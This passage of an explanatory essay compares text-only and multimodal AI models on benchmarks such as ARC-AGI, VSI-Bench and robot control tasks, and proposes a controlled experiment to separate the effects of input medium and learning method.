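### Text-only and multimodal models on text tasks

The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares V4 Pro with several models that accept images. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

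| Test | V4 Pro (text only) | Kimi K2.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 90.1 | 90.5 | 91.3 | 93.0 | 94.3 |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 37.7 | 36.4 | 40.0 | 39.8 | 44.4 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA-Verified) | 57.9 | 36.9 | 46.2 | 45.3 | 75.6 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 93.5 | 89.6 | 88.8 | – | 91.7 |
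| Very hard mathematics (Apex) | 38.3 | 24.0 | 34.5 | 54.1 | 60.9 |

V4 Pro had the best programming score but was more than 20 points behind Gemini in mathematics. DeepSeek ran these tests or collected the results itself, but Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, also found a gap. In April, it reported that the three strongest open models scored 34% to 36% on Humanity's Last Exam and GPT-5.5 scored 44%. One of those three was Kimi K2.6, which accepts images and did no better than V4 Pro. The gap therefore looks more like one between open models and the leading American companies' models than one between text-only models and models that accept images.

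By August the gap had narrowed. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* reports that, when models could use tools such as web search, GLM-5.3 scored 62.5% on the same exam, compared with 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.8, 63.9% for Claude Fable 5 and 64.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 came first among the eight models compared on a collection of professional tasks that Artificial Analysis scored.

GLM-5.3 also shows how much new training can improve a model without a new input medium. Z.ai built it from the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and changed only the later training. The company created large numbers of realistic programming tasks, some of which would take an engineer several days, and used programs to check whether the model had succeeded. The score on Terminal-Bench 3.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, rose from 4.6% to 28.3%, and the score on a software engineering test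 rose from 46.2% to 66.9%.

These gains support the view that method matters, although the new tasks also gave the model new content to learn from. They are weak evidence for or against the ceiling claim, because even people who think text has a ceiling would expect models to reach it on tasks like folding laundry, not on fixing software.

DeepSeek has come closest to adding images to a text model while changing little else. In August it released V4 Flash Vision Exp, a version of V4 Flash that also accepts pictures. The new version beat the text-only one on six of seven text benchmarks, according to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek debuts multimodal language model competitive with Opus 4.8* (2026). But some of the gains were small. DeepSeek reports a rise from 59.6% to 63.6% on DSBench-Hard and from 25.1% to 25.7% on AutomationBench. On ApexBench, whose tasks include images, the text-only model scored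 26.2% while ignoring the images, and the new version scored 36.5%.

The researcher who blogs as alexiglad claims in *The Future of Multimodal Does not Involve Text* that adding vision has not improved reasoning in text and often makes it worse. These results count against that claim. However, the vision version came out three weeks after the text-only version it was compared with, and DeepSeek may also have improved its training in other ways, so a gain of a few points on text tasks is weak evidence that the images helped. The larger gain on ApexBench is easier to explain, because the new model could see what the tasks were about.

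### Visual puzzles in the form of text

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, looks like a test of vision. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In this simple example, the rule is that the coloured square falls to the bottom:

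```
0 3 0        0 0 0
0 0 0   →    0 0 0
0 0 0        0 3 0
```

People see colours, but each puzzle is stored as lists of whole numbers (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*). *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) confirms that nearly all evaluations give models these numbers as text. A text-only model can therefore take the test on equal terms, much as it could read the circle written out as 64 digits.

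The ARC Prize Foundation released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The text-only models DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Zero scored 0.3%, according to eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’*. Models that accepted images scored little better, at 0% to 1.3%, while a human panel averaged 60%. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, the July 2026 version of DeepSeek's V4 Flash scored 61.4% and the August version of V4 Pro scored 61.3%. DeepSeek's text-only models thus rose from near zero to about the human average in 16 months, so the predicted stall has not happened for puzzles of this kind.

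Some of the progress may come from practice. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) warns of new forms of contamination, in which models benefit from having seen similar puzzles even if the test puzzles are secret. The foundation noticed, for example, that Gemini 3 referred to the grid numbers by ARC's colours for them, although the prompt had not mentioned colours.

A critic of text can also cite the best multimodal model, GPT-6.2, which scored 95.8%, about 34 points more than either DeepSeek model. But learning from images does not guarantee a high score. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and Gemini 3.6 Flash 60.4%, almost the same as the text-only models, while NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 1.9%. The developers of the leading models also had more money and computing power, and they publish too little for anyone to separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of training on images.

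DeepSeek's models illustrate the problem. V4.1 Flash, released in September, learned from images and text together and scored 72.9%, 11.5 points more than V4 Flash. But it was also nearly twice as large, with 552 billion parameters in its main network, according to AMAImedia's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026). In October, a minor update with no new medium raised the score by another 5.2 points. Letting the text-only V4 Flash write longer reasoning had a bigger effect than either change, raising its score from 46.0% at the lowest setting to 61.4% at the highest, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026).

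New puzzles reduce the worry that models score well because of practice. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 puzzles, each built around an idea such as "inside and outside" or "count", and gave them to open models as text. Qwen3.5-27B, which can also process images, scored highest, at 63.5%. Gemma-4-31B, another multimodal model, scored 58.0%, and the larger text-only gpt-oss model scored 45.4%.

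A critic of text-only training would predict that multimodal models have their biggest advantage on puzzles about spatial relations, because images teach models about space. Gemma's results fit this prediction. It led gpt-oss by about 18 points on the eight ideas that mostly concern positions and comparisons, but by only 7 on the eight that concern operations such as copying or counting. However, Qwen's lead over gpt-oss was similar on both kinds, at 19 and 17 points. The text-only gpt-oss also beat a smaller multimodal Qwen model by 12 points and an older text-only one, Qwen3-32B, by 35. Other differences between the models therefore matter at least as much as whatever images contribute.

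None of these models was reliable. When Mondorf and colleagues required a model to solve all ten test grids for a puzzle, the best score was below 24%. A model with an independent 63.5% chance of solving each grid would solve all ten only about 1% of the time. So the models had apparently found a rule that worked on all ten grids for some puzzles, and only part of a rule for many others.

### The same puzzles as pictures

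Beger and colleagues gave three multimodal models 480 related puzzles, designed to be easy for people, both as text and as images. OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% as text and 5.6% as images. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 60.2% and 5.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 66.0% and 4.2%. People, who saw the puzzles as images, solved 73.0%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid. When o3 could write programs to analyse the images, its score on them rose to 29.2%.

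Training on images did not give these models anything like human vision, but their scores on text also overstated their ability. Beger and colleagues asked for the rule behind each answer and found that the models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's. In a puzzle where the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects, Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size and then by the number that stood for their colour. Those numbers are arbitrary features of the text format, and a person looking at the picture would never consider them. When the puzzles were shown as images, many of the models' rules were right even though their grids were wrong.

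These models are from 2025, and newer ones may see grids better. The comparison still shows why a high ARC score is limited evidence of spatial understanding, if understanding means more than answering correctly.

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) tests something closer to experimenting. The solver enters a simple game without instructions and has to discover the rules and goal by acting. Last spring GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that in one common failure, the models correctly noticed what a single action did but formed a false idea of how the game worked. Both models had learned from images, so a lack of images can't have been the main problem.

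By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100%. These scores depend heavily on the software around the model. GPT-6 scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard software, and over 99% with software that used memory features designed by OpenAI. Even the lower score is far above GPT-5.5's, and the improvement came without a change from text to images. OpenAI has not published enough to show what caused the improvement. ARC Prize lists no ARC-AGI-3 score for the text-only V4 models, so this test does not yet provide direct evidence about text alone.

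### Spatial and physical reasoning from images and video

In late 2024 Jihan Yang and colleagues introduced VSI-Bench, which has more than 5,000 questions about videos of rooms, such as how far apart two pieces of furniture are or which way to turn on a route. People scored 79% on a sample of the questions, and the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 45%. The researchers traced about 71% of the mistakes they examined to spatial reasoning rather than to a failure to recognise objects or understand the question. Asking Gemini to map the room before answering raised its score on distance questions by ten points, so it had apparently extracted more information about the layout than it normally used.

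A year later, a team that included Yang trained a model called Cambrian-S on about 590,000 spatial questions and raised the score on VSI-Bench by 30 points. The medium was the same, but the training questions added new content as well as practice. The model still did badly at remembering or counting things over very long videos. A version that predicted representations of the next frame, and focused on the frames it predicted poorly, did much better. This supports the view that a better method can help where more video does not. However, some of the progress on such tests may be illusory, because Ellis Brown and colleagues showed that models can learn to answer many of the questions without the videos.

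Tests of basic physics from 2025 support the same conclusion. Florian Bordes and colleagues at Meta tested models on simulated scenes in which an object might vanish or pass through another one. People could nearly always tell which events were possible, while most models, despite training on large amounts of video, scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Models have improved since then on at least some visual tasks. ZeroBench, a set of 100 very hard questions about images, was published in early 2025, and all 20 models tested at the time scored zero. DeepSeek reports that V4 Flash Vision Exp correctly answers 35% of the questions when given five attempts at each.

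A text-only model can't take a video test, so a multimodal model's low score on one doesn't show that text alone would have done as well. In 2024 Jiayu Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by presenting maps, mazes and grids both as text and as images. Models with vision often did worse than the language models they were built on, even when given the image as well as the text. These models were small by today's standards, but adding images did not bring the predicted improvement in their spatial reasoning.

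### What robots gain from text and what they still need

Robots test practical know-how, which is where text should be weakest. In 2022 Google researchers connected PaLM, a language model trained only on text, to a robot in a kitchen. Their system, SayCan, chose each step by multiplying two probabilities:

score of a step = P(the step helps, according to PaLM) × P(the robot can do it now)

The second probability, the robot's chance of success, came from its own training. Suppose someone has spilt a drink, and PaLM gives "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3. If no sponge is in view, the robot's chance of success might be 0.05 for picking one up and 0.9 for finding one. Multiplying the two probabilities for each action gives scores of 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first.

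SayCan planned correctly for 84% of 101 instructions and carried out 74% of them successfully. Without the robot's estimates of what it could do, the share of correct plans fell to 67%. PaLM had learned a good deal from text about what to do with a sponge, but nothing about whether one was within reach. The robot had learned to grasp from physical data.

Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, combined these parts in a single network. Researchers took a model trained on images and text from the web and trained it further to output movements as tokens. In situations missing from the robot data, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for an earlier system without the web training. It could, for example, pick out a rock as an improvised hammer. The web training helped it decide what to do with familiar movements but taught it no new ones. All its arm movements were variations on those in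 the robot data, which 13 robots had taken 17 months to collect. Because the web data included images, RT-2 doesn't show how much of the benefit came from text.

A network that learned from video without text can also control a robot. In 2025, Meta trained V-JEPA 2, a larger version of LeCun's video system, on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. It could then pick up and place unfamiliar objects in new laboratories, with a success rate of 65% to 80%. Such simple tasks therefore don't require text, though the system still needed some data about the effects of the robot's movements.

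Models trained on richer data can also learn shortcuts. Xie and Alanwar tested robot controllers that receive both camera images and a written instruction. When only the instruction identified the task, one controller completed the right task in 97% of trials. In other scenes, the layout had always matched the instruction during training, so the controller could learn to ignore the words. When the researchers swapped the instruction in those scenes, it never completed the instructed task. Training a single controller on both kinds of scene did not help. It followed the instruction in 98% of trials in the first kind and none in the second. Another controller, π0.5, followed the swapped instruction 28% of the time and completed neither task 42% of the time.

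The first controller could clearly follow an instruction, but it ignored the instruction in the other scenes because its training had never required it to follow one there. Spiegel expects this kind of fault from a system that keeps only what helps it predict. Training on scenes where the instruction conflicts with the layout might fix the fault, but adding more cameras would not.

### An experiment with two media and two learning methods

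All these comparisons change several things at once. Psychologists faced a similar problem with animals. In 1963 Richard Held, who later tested Molyneux's question, and Alan Hein separated seeing from acting by raising kittens in pairs. One kitten walked around in a harness connected by a beam to a basket that carried the other, so both saw much the same things. In later tests, the kittens that had walked judged depth normally, while those that had been carried did not until they had spent some time moving freely.

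Researchers could do the same with networks and also vary the medium. They could simulate a flat world, seen from the side, in which eight objects fall, roll and collide. One network would receive each moment as a picture divided into 64 patches. Another would receive a list with eight tokens per object: one each for shape, colour, size and angle, and two each for horizontal and vertical position. No object would hide another, and a program would check that each picture could be converted into the list and back. Both networks would receive the same information in 64 tokens, which would test Chalmers's claim directly and make it easy to give them the same amount of computation.

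All the networks would learn to predict what happens next. In each medium, one network would also choose which objects to push, and the other would learn from a recording of those pushes and their results. The test would use new cases, such as speeds outside the training range, new combinations of shape and colour, and stacks from which someone removes a block. Each network would try to pick the correct outcome from four options, so guessing would score 25%.

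The scores in this table are invented. They show what different results would mean.

| Invented result | Text, observes | Text, acts | Images, observes | Images, acts | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images help | 40% | 42% | 75% | 77% | The medium matters even when the information is the same |
| Acting helps | 40% | 75% | 42% | 77% | The learning method matters and text is little handicap |
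| Each helps separately | 40% | 55% | 56% | 70% | Both explanations are partly right |
| Only the combination helps | 40% | 42% | 41% | 80% | A learner needs to see the results of its own actions |
| Nothing helps | 75% | 76% | 75% | 77% | Observing in text is enough for this world |

If images and acting each help separately, images raise the average from 47.5% to 63% and acting raises it from 48% to 62.5%, so the two matter about equally. If only the combination helps, acting adds 39 points with images but only two with text, so averages like these would be misleading.

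The researchers would need to test more than one size of network. If text lags behind images at first but catches up with more training, that supports the inefficiency claim, while levelling off at a lower score supports the ceiling claim, at least for this kind of network. An advantage for images might also come from a design that suits pictures, so the researchers should try more than one design. They should also repeat each run from several random starting points.

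Researchers should also add a network that learns from descriptions written by people who watched the same scenes. If the complete lists do as well as the pictures and the descriptions do much worse, the problem is what people leave out of their writing. That would confirm the best argument against ordinary text, but it wouldn't show a problem with text as a medium. To test LeCun's training objective rather than action, researchers could keep all the networks as observers and have half of them predict representations instead of tokens or patches.

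A result in a world of eight objects might not hold in a real kitchen or for models a million times larger. But the experiment would cost much less than training a commercial model, and it would isolate a difference that comparisons between commercial models cannot.

### What developers are betting on

Developers can invest without settling the question, and most are pursuing several approaches. DeepSeek's newest Flash models process images natively. Z.ai kept its flagship text-only but calls the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash the "first native multimodal model in the GLM-5 series" in its *Model Overview*. Customers want models that can read charts and screens, so adding image input is poor evidence that the companies think text has reached its limit. Both companies also rely heavily on reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models for V4, partly with reinforcement learning,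 and then trained one model to imitate them all.

Alexiglad, who wants text to matter much less, predicts that within five to ten years the most powerful multimodal systems will learn from video and audio. These match each other naturally. For example, the sight and sound of a door slamming occur at the same moment. Text would remain a convenient way for people to communicate with the systems. This is his personal forecast, and it depends on developers finding a good way for systems to learn from recordings.

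LeCun is betting on a change of both medium and method. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), which announced in March 2026 that it had raised about a billion dollars. Its stated aim is to build systems that understand the real world, have lasting memory, can reason and plan, and are controllable and safe. It plans to build on LeCun's work on predicting representations instead of every detail, and to learn from cameras and other sensors. It hopes to use the results in industrial control, robotics, wearable devices and healthcare. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, has said that it is starting with basic research and will not have a product within a few months, though an ordinary AI start-up might.
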